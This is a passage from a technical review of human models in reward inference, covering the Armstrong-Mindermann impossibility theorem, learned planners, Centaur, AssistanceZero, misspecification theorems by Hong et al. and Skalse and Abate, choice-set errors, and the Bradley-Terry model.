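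The flexible model unexpectedly failed to overtake the wrong structured model, because more accurate predictions did not lead to better driving. The robot's planner looks only a few steps ahead. With the aggressive driver, the structured model wrongly predicted that the human would slow down a lot, so the planner calculated that merging in front was worthwhile. Merging was not worthwhile over those few steps, but it was over the whole drive, so the wrong prediction compensated for the planner's short horizon. When a network predicted the aggressive driver more accurately, the same planner hung back. In another task, the two errors could just as easily make each other worse.

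Some of the altered drivers were also easier for the robot to handle. Myopic, panicking and bounded-controls drivers go more slowly, so a robot that tries to merge in front of them succeeds even without an accurate model of how they drive.

The learners were also trained with the original driver and then tested with the altered ones. The structured model transferred better overall. With the three slower drivers, its robot kept merging and received even more reward than with the original driver, while the network predicted and drove poorly in situations unlike its training data. The structured learner also did better with the aggressive and obstructed-view drivers. Both learners did as well as before with the lane-prediction and blind-spot-protective drivers, who behave much like the original.

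The study exists in two versions that disagree. The abstract of the 2019 version says that black-box methods eventually dominate. In that version, the robot approached a human from behind and tried to get them to move out of its lane. Swamy and colleagues later realised that this task was too easy, because most wrong predictions also had the human moving out of the way and so led to the right plan. They designed the merging task for the 2020 revision, and black-box methods did not perform best in it. They still expect flexible models to perform best on average, given enough of the right data. The crossing point in the stylised calculation at the start, where the flexible learner overtakes, therefore appeared in only one of the two tasks.

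### Why every goal fits every behaviour

The robot car had its own goal and needed the human's only to aid prediction, but an assistant has no goal apart from the person's. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone, however much of it is observed, cannot separate what a person wants from how they go about getting it, biases included.

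A person can be modelled as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and the planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, with all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the policy π = p(R), which is what the person does in each situation. The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π.

For the proof, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R.

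Suppose the office worker takes coffee every morning. They might love coffee and take what they like. They might also prefer tea, or dislike both drinks, and take coffee out of habit regardless of what they like. A learner that allows any planner, meaning any way of turning preferences into choices, can't infer from these choices which drink the worker likes, if either.

The theorem holds even for a learner that knows exactly what the person does in every situation, so more observation does not help. This makes the problem worse than the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, which a learner that knows the person is optimal can overcome by watching them in enough different environments.

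The consequences for an assistant could be severe. Let regret be the reward that an assistant loses by following policy π instead of the best policy for the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which says that for any π,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

So whatever the assistant does, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst possible. The assistant cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with what the person did.

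Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones, and a planner that ignores what the person wants looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, a measure known as Kolmogorov complexity. Three absurd explanations turn out to be very short:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces π regardless.
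- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation that reproduces the person's behaviour must contain enough information to generate π, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of π. Each of the absurd explanations adds only a few lines of code to such a description, so it is about as short as an explanation can be in any programming language that can express those steps briefly.

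The true explanation is probably longer, because it also has to identify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the person would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann could not prove that the true explanation is longer, and present it as a conjecture. They support it with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational, between and within cultures, and that one person's view can change with the order of the questions.

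Another of their results does not depend on the conjecture. If both halves of the true explanation are reversed, the person wants the opposite of what they really want and pursues it as badly as possible. This reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour and is longer by little more than two minus signs. So even if the true explanation is simple, preferring simpler explanations does not distinguish it from the reversed one.

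Yet people routinely work out each other's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation, such as which goals are likely and what roughly sensible behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions. A learner needs some too, but the theorem does not establish how many. It covers every conceivable planner, including implausible ones, so a few modest assumptions might be enough.

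### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, which rules out a planner that produces arbitrary behaviour in each task. This assumption does not rule out reversed goals, so they needed a second one. One of their algorithms requires knowing the person's reward function in some of the tasks, and the other assumes that the person is close to optimal.

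Both use a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the repeated Bellman updates of a perfect planner. The layers contain adjustable numbers, so the network can learn to plan in a biased way. It takes a map and a reward function and gives the probability of each move. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, can adjust either the planner or the rewards to fit the behaviour while the other stays fixed.

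With known rewards, the algorithm has two steps:

1. It trains the planner on 7,000 tasks where it has both the person's behaviour and the reward function.
2. It freezes the planner and, in 1,000 other tasks, searches for rewards that would make the planner reproduce the person's behaviour.

Without known rewards, it has three:

1. It simulates an optimal planner on 7,000 random tasks and trains the network to copy it.
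2. It uses this network to make a first estimate of the rewards behind the person's behaviour in 8,000 tasks.
3. It adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit that behaviour better.

The tasks were 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a positive or negative reward. There were six kinds of simulated people. One was optimal, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident about this. The other two discounted the future hyperbolically, but one gave in to small rewards along the way while the other foresaw the temptation and took a detour around it. Each kind was simulated with and without Boltzmann noise, for a total of twelve versions.

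Shah and colleagues then computed an optimal plan for the inferred rewards and measured the true reward it collected as a percentage of the maximum. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational person and used it to infer rewards. They also replaced the network with an exact planner that assumed an optimal person. The first two columns below show averages across the simulated people.

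| Learner | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network, learned with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network, learned without known rewards | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner, assumes optimal | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Among the learners that used the network, those that learned the planner did best overall. But a neural network plans only approximately, which lowers performance. When the simulated person was optimal, the exact planner scored 98.1%, the network that learned from known rewards scored 86.9%, and the one that learned without them scored 88.5%. (The main text gives 86.2% instead of 88.5%, but the full results list 86.2% under a variant of the algorithm.) Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a neural planner is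 much larger than the gain from learning the biases.

For people without noise, learning the planner did no better than assuming an optimal person with the same network, even though five of the six people were biased. Using the exact planner did about nine points better. Shah and colleagues suggest that a person who makes no random errors usually ends up at the best square, so a learner that assumes optimality can find that square without understanding the bias.

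The conclusion does not hold for people who make random errors. The exact planner fell to 48.1% because it could not account for these errors, and the network that learned from known rewards scored almost twice that. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have closed this gap, but the study did not include one. In the study, the exact planner beat a learned one when its model of the person was mildly wrong, but not when the model was badly wrong.

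The results also illustrate the impossibility theorem. As in the example of the cook, the learner that best predicted behaviour was not the best at inferring the goal. Shah and colleagues tested how well each learner predicted the person's moves on new maps with the same rewards but different walls. High accuracy was hard to reach because several moves were often equally good. In one variant, the network did not start as a copy of an optimal planner, and the algorithm fitted the planner and the rewards together from scratch. With an optimal person, this variant predicted 72.4% of moves correctly, more than any other learner, but a plan based on its rewards collected only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted 25.7% of moves, fewer than any other learner, but its rewards were the best.

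The experiment also used far more data than anyone could collect from one person. Each simulated person supplied complete policies for 8,000 maps, and one of the algorithms was also given the rewards for 7,000 of them.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, also start from examples of behaviour with known rewards, but they train a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, without a planner. One part of the network summarises the task from a set of recorded behaviours, and another uses that summary to predict the reward in a given situation. Training minimises the average prediction error. This removes the approximate planner that limited Shah and colleagues' method, and Schwarzer and colleagues report results close to the maximum on their benchmark.

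Since the network does not assume that the behaviour is an attempt to earn reward, it can in principle also learn from gestures. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data their method infers rewards as well as any method could, provided the behaviour in training is of the same kind as the behaviour the learner meets later. A network that learned from people who point at what they want, for example, would have no basis for interpreting people who nod instead.

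### Models trained on many people

Since 2019, researchers have gathered much larger records of human behaviour and used them to train language models that had already learned a lot about people from text. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) converted 160 psychology experiments into a plain-text dataset called Psych-101, with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict each choice from what the participant had seen and done so far, and named the resulting model Centaur. *Nature* published the work in 2025.

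Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's log loss on these participants' choices was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had built by hand for each type of experiment. This means, roughly, that Centaur gave the participants' actual choices a probability of 64%, and the hand-built models gave them 57%. Centaur did better in all but one experiment. It also did better when the experiment changed. In a familiar task with a new cover story, magic carpets instead of spaceships, its loss was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for the hand-built model. In a gambling task with three options, its loss was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for the hand-built model, although the training data had included the task only with other numbers of options.

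With enough data, a flexible model now predicts people's behavior in laboratory tasks better than most structured models do. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the comparison is a little unfair to the structured models. Researchers normally fit these models to each participant's own earlier choices, but here the models had to predict the choices of new participants.

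Sceptics also suspected that Centaur had found a shortcut, such as predicting the next choice from earlier ones without using the details of the task. Oh and Gobet (2026) tested this in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* with smaller models trained on the same data. When they removed the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When they also blanked out what participants saw and the feedback they got, but kept the layout and the earlier choices, the models did worse than guessing. The predictions therefore depend on the details of the task.

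In the same study, each doubling of the number of participants brought a smaller improvement than the last on familiar experiments, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match one with 70 billion. On 18 experiments unlike those in the training data, performance varied much more between models, and the largest were clearly the best. All 14 models that Oh and Gobet trained beat the best untrained model on familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones. They suspect that a wider range of experiments would help more than additional participants. Swamy and colleagues' black-box learners had a similar problem, since they lacked the right kind of data.

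### Acting like a person

Predicting someone's next choice from their real history is easier than behaving like them from start to finish, which is what a simulated person must do when an assistant trains with it. Namazova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task in which one option pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap halfway through. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice will get most choices right and miss only the person's switch to the other option. But when the model plays by itself, it keeps choosing the old option after the swap.

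Centaur had some of this trouble when Namazova and colleagues let it play the game alone. It adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs never changed its choice. The original Llama model predicted choices less well but adapted more normally. Both were judged against a simple simulated learner, not people. But Centaur also departed from human data in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where players must work out an unstated rule that changes without warning. This test was not in its training data, and a hand-built model was better at both predicting people's choices and playing like them.

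The two groups disagree about another gambling task, in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur explored much as people do, but Namazova and colleagues found that the number of turns left did not affect Centaur the way it affects people. Both groups used the same published experiment, but Binz and colleagues summarised the behaviour with fitted parameters, while Namazova and colleagues used the share of best choices on each turn.

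Developers might also use an ordinary chatbot to stand in for a person, but Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found that the training that turns language models into assistants nearly always made them worse at predicting people. They compared models before and after this training on a larger dataset, with 208,000 participants and almost 26 million responses. The effect is small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, but it has grown with each generation of the Qwen models they tested, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Models without this training keep getting better at predicting people.

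Giving the models information about each participant, including age, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis, made almost no difference to how well they predicted that participant's responses. An assistant serves a particular person, so a model that captures only how people behave in general may miss what sets that person apart.

General-purpose models also still predict people less accurately than is possible. *CogGym* (2026) compares 50 language models with people on 258 experiments, mostly about common-sense reasoning. On the text experiments, the best model explains 59% of the variation in people's judgements, while the judgements of one half of the participants explain 93% of the variation in the other half's. Newer and larger models do better, but progress has been much slower than in mathematics and coding.

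### From predicting people to helping them

None of these models infers what people want. Pirolli (2025) objects in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur is a step towards a model of "behavior sans cognition". In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, Centaur learns the policy, but no amount of further data of the same kind would settle how to divide that policy into a planner and a reward function.

*AssistanceZero* uses a model of people learned from data in which their goals are known. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs. To create the simulated player they needed for training, they recorded five people in 18 building sessions, each with the target house visible on screen as a transparent blueprint.

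The comparison included reward-based simulated players, which tried to finish the house as well as they could, and players that used a neural network to imitate the recorded people. One of the reward-based players acted with roughly Boltzmann noise. The loss in the table is the log loss on people's real actions, and the other columns give the share of the house completed.

| Simulated player | Loss | After 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
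|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based, noisy | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-based, planning ahead | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The noisily rational player was a very poor model of people. It gave their real actions an average probability of about five in a million, compared with 15% for the imitating network, and it built more than twice as fast as they did. The network predicted people best but built too slowly, because its small errors accumulated when it acted alone. Adding some planning towards the goal reduced accuracy only slightly and brought the speed close to that of real people. The network also predicted better when it had a memory of earlier actions, which may have let it adjust to each player's skill.

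Laidlaw and colleagues trained their final assistant with the combined model and tested it with real people. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its help at 3.1 out of 5, against 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant that learned by imitating such a helper. If a player removed one misplaced block, the assistant often removed the others like it.

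This work successfully inferred goals with a largely learned human model, from only 18 recorded sessions. The network could learn how a known goal leads to actions because the researchers had chosen the goal and shown it to every player. Records of everyday behavior don't specify what people's goals were.

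## How much damage a small error in the human model can do

Every human model will be at least slightly wrong, whether researchers write it by hand or train it on data. Improving the model will bring the learner closer to what people want if small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward, but it guarantees nothing if even a tiny error can make that reward completely wrong. Two groups have proved theorems about this and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Hong and colleagues are optimistic that better human models will give better rewards, while Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. The theorems are compatible because the two groups measure error differently and make different assumptions about which rewards are possible.

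### A tiny error that ruins the inference

Hong and colleagues represent the reward function with a list of numbers, θ. The learner picks the θ that makes the person's actions most probable under its human model. They measure the model's error as the KL divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the model's, and the reward's error as the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one. They do not measure how well the learner's plans turn out, because someone may later use the reward in an unfamiliar environment, and some environments magnify even small errors in θ.

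The first theorem is a negative result that holds for any problem with continuous actions, such as steering angles, and for any human model and any set of demonstrations. However small a divergence from the model is allowed, there is a possible person who stays within it in every situation and for every reward function, yet the learner's estimate of that person's reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. Each demonstrated action is also the one this person was most likely to take, so the result does not depend on the person acting out of character.

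One of their examples, with numbers added, shows how this can happen. A person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and θ, also between 0 and 1, determines which end they like. A learner that sees a single setting of 0.99 infers a θ close to 1. But suppose that people with a θ close to 0 are a billion times as likely as the Boltzmann model predicts to pick a point in an interval around 0.99 that is a trillionth wide. They would still land there only about six times in 10,000, so the KL divergence is only about 0.01. Yet their probability density is highest in that interval, and the learner that sees 0.99 gets θ almost exactly backwards.

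The example is contrived because the theorem starts with fixed demonstrations and then constructs a person to fit them. A learner with thousands of this person's dial settings would find that nearly all of them fit a θ close to 0. Hong and colleagues therefore think such cases are unlikely in practice.

### When the reward error stays in proportion

Their second theorem averages over the demonstrations a person might give, and adds a condition called strong log-concavity. Suppose one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against θ. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. The evidence then has a single peak, and values of θ further from the peak fit clearly worse. Under this condition,

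expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average covers only the situations the person encounters and only their true reward function. Hong and colleagues also assume that the correct human model would recover the true θ from the same data, which leaves out sampling error and ambiguity.

Suppose the learner has unlimited data. Let L(θ) be the average log-probability that the learner's model gives to the person's actions, θ* the true value of θ, and θ̂ the value the learner picks.

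1. The learner picks θ̂ to maximise L, and L has a curvature of at least c, so L(θ̂) − L(θ*) is at least (c/2)(θ̂ − θ*)².
2. The same difference equals the KL divergence at θ* minus the divergence at θ̂. Divergences are never negative, so the difference is at most the divergence at θ*.
3. Putting these together, (θ̂ − θ*)² is at most 2/c times the divergence at θ*.

The bound is weak for people who rarely make mistakes, because c is small for them. For a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who chooses between two options, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the better one. If the options never differ by more than 1 in value, p is at most 73.1%, c is about 0.2, and the factor 2/c is about 10. If they can differ by as much as 5, p can reach 99.3% and the factor is about 300.

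The condition fails if an action becomes less likely as some reward rises, and then more likely again as it rises further. Hong and colleagues expect this to be unusual. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. But they give a simple counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is the best action if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If a learner sees the person move up, two separate ranges of θ can explain it.

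Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence for particular biases. If a short-sighted person discounts future rewards by γ* and the learner assumes γ̂, then

average KL divergence ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ̂ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̂)(1 − γ*)]

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest size of a reward. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1, an assumed discount of 0.9 and an actual one of 0.8, this gives 2 × 4 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 40 nats, the unit of KL divergence for natural logarithms. That rules nothing out. With these settings, the learner's model never gives an action a probability below about e⁻²¹, so the divergence could not exceed about 21 nats anyway. To bring the bound below 1 nat, the two discounts would have to agree to within about 0.001. The formula shows that the worst possible divergence shrinks as the learner's discount approaches the person's, but it is far too loose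 to certify a system.

### Tests with simulated and real people

Since the bounds are loose, Hong and colleagues also ran experiments to measure the errors in practice. In three small gridworlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1, with lava along the way. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The learner knew everything about the reward except the value of the goal, and assumed the person was noisily optimal.

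Some of the simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, so they were too keen on the goal. Others were short-sighted and favoured the nearer square. In all three grids, the reward error grew with the KL divergence, and small divergences came with small errors. The divergence also predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did. In one grid, for example, the same misjudgement about slipping changed the person's behaviour more than in the others and led to a larger reward error.

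The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game where the player fires thrusters to land a craft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the thrusters pushed sideways, and others had not finished learning to fly.

To test with human data, Hong and colleagues collected flights from ten people and trained a single policy to imitate them all. The participants tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's human model mixed this imitation policy with a near-optimal pilot. The inferred position became more accurate as the imitation policy's share of the mixture increased.

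This is encouraging, but it tests only one way of moving from a wrong model to the right one. The right model was available only because the imitation policy was also used in place of the person. The learner also inferred only one number in every experiment, which matters for the comparison with Skalse and Abate's results.

### How far apart two reward functions are

Skalse and Abate object to measuring reward error by the numerical distance between reward functions. Suppose one reward function gives tea 1 and coffee 0, and another gives tea 100 and coffee 0. They are 99 apart but lead to the same choices. If tea is instead worth 0.01 in one and −0.01 in the other, with coffee still at 0, they are only 0.02 apart but lead to opposite choices.

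They use a measure from *STARC* (2023), which compares how two reward functions rank policies. It has three steps:

1. Remove everything that cannot affect the ranking. One such change, potential shaping, pays some reward early and takes it back later, adjusted for the discount. Another, redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Of all the versions that differ only in these ways, keep the one with the smallest overall size.
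2. Rescale the result to a length of 1, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not affect the ranking either.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

A STARC distance of 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Geometrically, 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. (Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as nearly a right angle, but their formula gives 0.71 for a right angle.)

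This measure is justified because a small distance limits regret, which here means how much a person can lose when a system switches to a policy that the inferred reward ranks at least as high. *STARC* proves that the distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst such loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. Any other measure that does this must agree with it up to constant factors. An older measure, EPIC, lacks this property, and can put two reward functions almost as far apart as possible even when they differ only by redistribution and so rank all policies identically.

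Skalse and Abate define when a human model is robust. Let f be the learner's model and g the way the person really turns rewards into behaviour. The model f is ε-robust to g if every reward function that explains the person's behaviour under f is within ε of the true one. The same must hold when f is correct, and the person must never behave in a way that f rules out. This standard is strict because a model fails if even one pair of true and inferred reward functions is more than ε apart.

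### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate found that a person meets this standard for the Boltzmann model exactly when they behave as a Boltzmann-rational person with slightly different wants would. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a longer paper, corrects a constant in the original result. With the corrected constant, an ε of 0.05 allows the wants to differ by about a tenth of their size, not counting changes that don't affect the ranking of policies.

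It is hard to tell whether a real bias fits this description, but earlier results are easier to interpret. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when the inferred reward leads to exactly the same best policies as the true one. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour cannot guarantee this under any misspecification. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can guarantee it for any pattern of mistakes, as long as the person has some chance of taking every action in every situation and takes the best action more often than any other.

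That wide tolerance covers people who slip more often when they are tired, or who make some kinds of mistake more than others. A tea lover who takes coffee on 60% of mornings because the pot is nearer falls outside it, as does a procrastinator who usually puts off a task that they should start today.

The tolerance shrinks if the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly. The Boltzmann model then tolerates only a wrong β. This stricter standard probably explains why Schwarzer and colleagues summarise the 2023 paper as showing that a wrong human model almost always gives an incorrect reward function. That summary is too pessimistic for a system that only needs the best policy.

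Even when a wrong β does damage, the damage can be modest. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a demonstrator whose noise differs from what the learner assumes, and finds that the demonstrator's suboptimality, as the learner would measure it, grows with the square of the mismatch. Halving the mismatch therefore cuts this measured suboptimality to about a quarter.

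### Small changes in behaviour

Skalse and Abate's more worrying theorem is about continuous human models, in which small changes in the reward lead to small changes in behaviour. The Boltzmann model is one example. They prove that, for any ε below 1, no continuous model is ε-robust to all changes in behaviour below a given size, however small that size is.

The office worker example shows why. Suppose tea is worth 0.01 more to the worker than coffee, and β is 1. The model then predicts that they take tea on 50.25% of mornings. If the nearer coffee pot reduces this to 49.75%, the learner infers that coffee is worth 0.01 more than tea. The true and inferred rewards rank the drinks in opposite orders, and STARC removes the scale of the rewards, so the STARC distance between them is 1, the maximum. But the worker loses only 0.01 when the assistant brings coffee instead of tea.

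According to the longer 2024 paper, the proof relies on reward functions very close to zero, which may be rare. The shorter paper shows that the problem can also arise when rewards are large, since tea could be worth 10.01 and coffee 10. It would help to know that the difference between them is large. If everyone preferred one drink by at least 1, tea lovers would take tea on at least 73.1% of mornings, and a bias would have to shift their choices by more than 23 percentage points before coffee became the more common drink.

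### A slightly wrong discount

Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's discount differs at all from the person's, none of the standard human models is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This holds in every environment where actions make a difference, and it does not require the person to be nearly indifferent. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so a learner is unlikely to have the exact value.

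Suppose a person leaving work can go straight home, which is worth 0, or stop at a café first. Stopping gives a reward of x on arrival and y one step later, so it is worth x + γy to someone with discount factor γ. For this person, x = 1, y = 0 and γ = 0.90. With β = 1, they stop 73.1% of the time.

The learner assumes a discount of 0.91, so it finds that any x and y for which x + 0.91y = 1 explain the behaviour perfectly. The true values do, but so do x = −909 and y = 1,000. At the person's real discount of 0.9, those values would make the stop worth −909 + 900 = −9, so an assistant that used them would send the person straight home. If the learner's discount were wrong by only 0.001, the same mistake could happen with rewards about ten times as large.

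The learner can make a large error here only if it considers such extreme rewards. If it knew that y was between −10 and 10, every reward function it could infer would value the stop between 0.9 and 1.1 under the person's real discount, close to the true value of 1. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards can remove some of their negative results. If only one step is rewarded, for example, a wrong discount doesn't affect which policies are best. But the restriction must still allow the true reward function, and a designer may not know enough to ensure this.

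A matching theorem holds for dynamics, meaning the learner's beliefs about what actions lead to. Suppose the person walks on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to end up right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes, and another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. A step to the right earns an average of 1 under both, so the person would take it equally often. On a grid that is not slippery, the first function rewards that step and the second penalises it. A learner that believes the grid is not slippery can therefore infer a reward that penalises the moves the person wants to make.

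### Why the two verdicts differ

The café example also shows why Hong and colleagues' bound does not rule out these failures. The person's behaviour depends only on x + γy, so the learner can change x and y without affecting the likelihood of the observed choices, as long as x + γy stays the same. Because the likelihood is flat in that direction, c is zero and the bound is infinite. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that only one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate reply that most real problems violate this assumption, and they call strong log-concavity an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined.

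If the learner knew that y was 0, it would only have to infer x, and it would correctly infer that x is 1 whatever discount it assumed. The learners in Hong and colleagues' experiments similarly had to infer a single number that clearly affected behaviour.

Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper shows that even a learner with a correct model of the person cannot guarantee the best policy if the environment's dynamics or the discount changes. Some of the damage in their theorems therefore occurs because behaviour reveals so little about the reward, and a more accurate account of human biases would not remove that damage.

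The guarantees also differ, because Hong and colleagues bound an average for a person with a particular reward function, while Skalse and Abate require the learner to do well for every reward function that might be true. An error that is small by one measure need not be small by the other. When the learner wrongly infers that the worker slightly prefers coffee, the difference in value goes from 0.01 to −0.01. The squared error is only 0.0004, but the STARC distance is 1.

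Together, the results favour learners that infer a few reward parameters, each with a clear effect on behaviour. For these learners, it is reasonable to expect a more accurate human model to give a more accurate reward estimate, which fits Chan and colleagues' finding that approximate knowledge of a bias often helps. The same expectation is not justified for a learner with a separate free parameter for every situation, because many combinations of values may explain the same behaviour.

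Newer papers also prove positive results by limiting what can go wrong. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner that cannot observe the whole situation and has only an approximate model of how it changes. The resulting errors in the learner's beliefs distort its description of the behaviours people compare, but only in proportion to their size. The proof uses strong convexity, a curvature condition much like Hong and colleagues', to bound the error in the reward. It still assumes that people compare behaviours according to the Bradley–Terry formula. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows the human model to be wrong, but only if a reward function close to the true one would explain the person's behaviour. The learner's total error is then its ordinary estimation error plus the gap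 between those two reward functions.

### When the learner is wrong about the options

An assumption can look almost right and still predict behaviour badly, as when a learner does not know that a driver's faster road is closed. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye, and who never notices a cheaper pack with more peanuts.

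Suppose the cheap pack is worth 2 more to the shopper than the flashy one, and a robot wrongly assumes the shopper saw both. The robot starts with even odds on which pack is worth 2 more. With β = 1, one purchase of the flashy pack moves the odds to 7.4 to 1 that the shopper prefers it, and three purchases move them to about 400 to 1. The robot has overlooked only one fact about the shopper, but its model gives a 12% probability to a choice the shopper makes every time. That is a KL divergence of 2.1 nats, so even a bound proportional to the divergence would allow a large error.

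Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in four simulated grids with patches of lava. The simulated person knew the available routes and demonstrated the best one. The robot assumed a different set of routes and tried to infer how the person felt about lava and about taking longer. The researchers picked the two sets at random, with 24 trials for each type of error. Regret is how much worse the robot did than one that knew the person's real options, so a negative figure means the mistake helped.

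| The robot's mistake | Could the person take the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's routes | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds routes the person did not have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds routes the person did not have | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every type of error, so the robot's mistake usually did no harm. But when the robot both left out and added routes, and the person could not take the best route in the two sets combined, regret reached 24.7 in the worst trial. That trial alone accounts for about half of the average regret of 2.059.

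The damage is greatest when the person picks the least bad of several poor routes and the robot assumes that every alternative was better. In one trial, the person could choose only between two long routes through lava and took the one with slightly less of it. The robot left the worse route out of the person's options and wrongly included shorter routes with less lava. It inferred that the person wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible, when the person wanted a short walk through as little as possible.

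When the person can take the best route, the robot's mistakes about which other routes were available tend to cancel out. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same route from either of two sets of routes, and if the robot is equally likely to mistake each set for the other. An equal benefit from one mistake then offsets any harm from the other. Real mistakes may not be this balanced, since people often overlook options that a robot can see.

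Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume a large set of options when in doubt. A set that includes everything the person could have done may contain routes the person did not have, but it cannot omit any they did have, so it avoids the worst type of error in the table. Assuming a large set can still lead to errors. In another test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because they took "goal" to mean the end of the trip. The robot also considered one route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. It assumed the person had rejected this route and therefore misjudged what they wanted, with a regret of 0.666.

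## Human models in the training of language models

When developers train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers, the usual human model is Bradley–Terry, the two-option version of the Boltzmann model. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′, given prompt x, as

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function. Developers fit r by minimising the average of

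−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over the recorded comparisons, where y⁺ is the answer the person picked and y⁻ the one they rejected. This loss is 0.69 if the two answers have equal rewards, and 0.13 if the reward of the picked answer is higher by 2.

### What Bradley–Terry saves

Suppose people compare 100 answers to one prompt. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a reward and predicts all the preferences from those rewards. It has 99 free parameters rather than 100, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the predicted preferences. A table with a separate probability for each pair of answers would have 4,950. Estimating one probability near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 comparisons, so filling in the table would take almost half a million.

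The model requires fewer comparisons because each one also provides evidence about other pairs. If people prefer A to B 73.1% of the time and B to C 73.1% of the time, both reward differences are 1, and the model predicts, without any direct comparisons of A and C, that people will prefer A to C 88.1% of the time.

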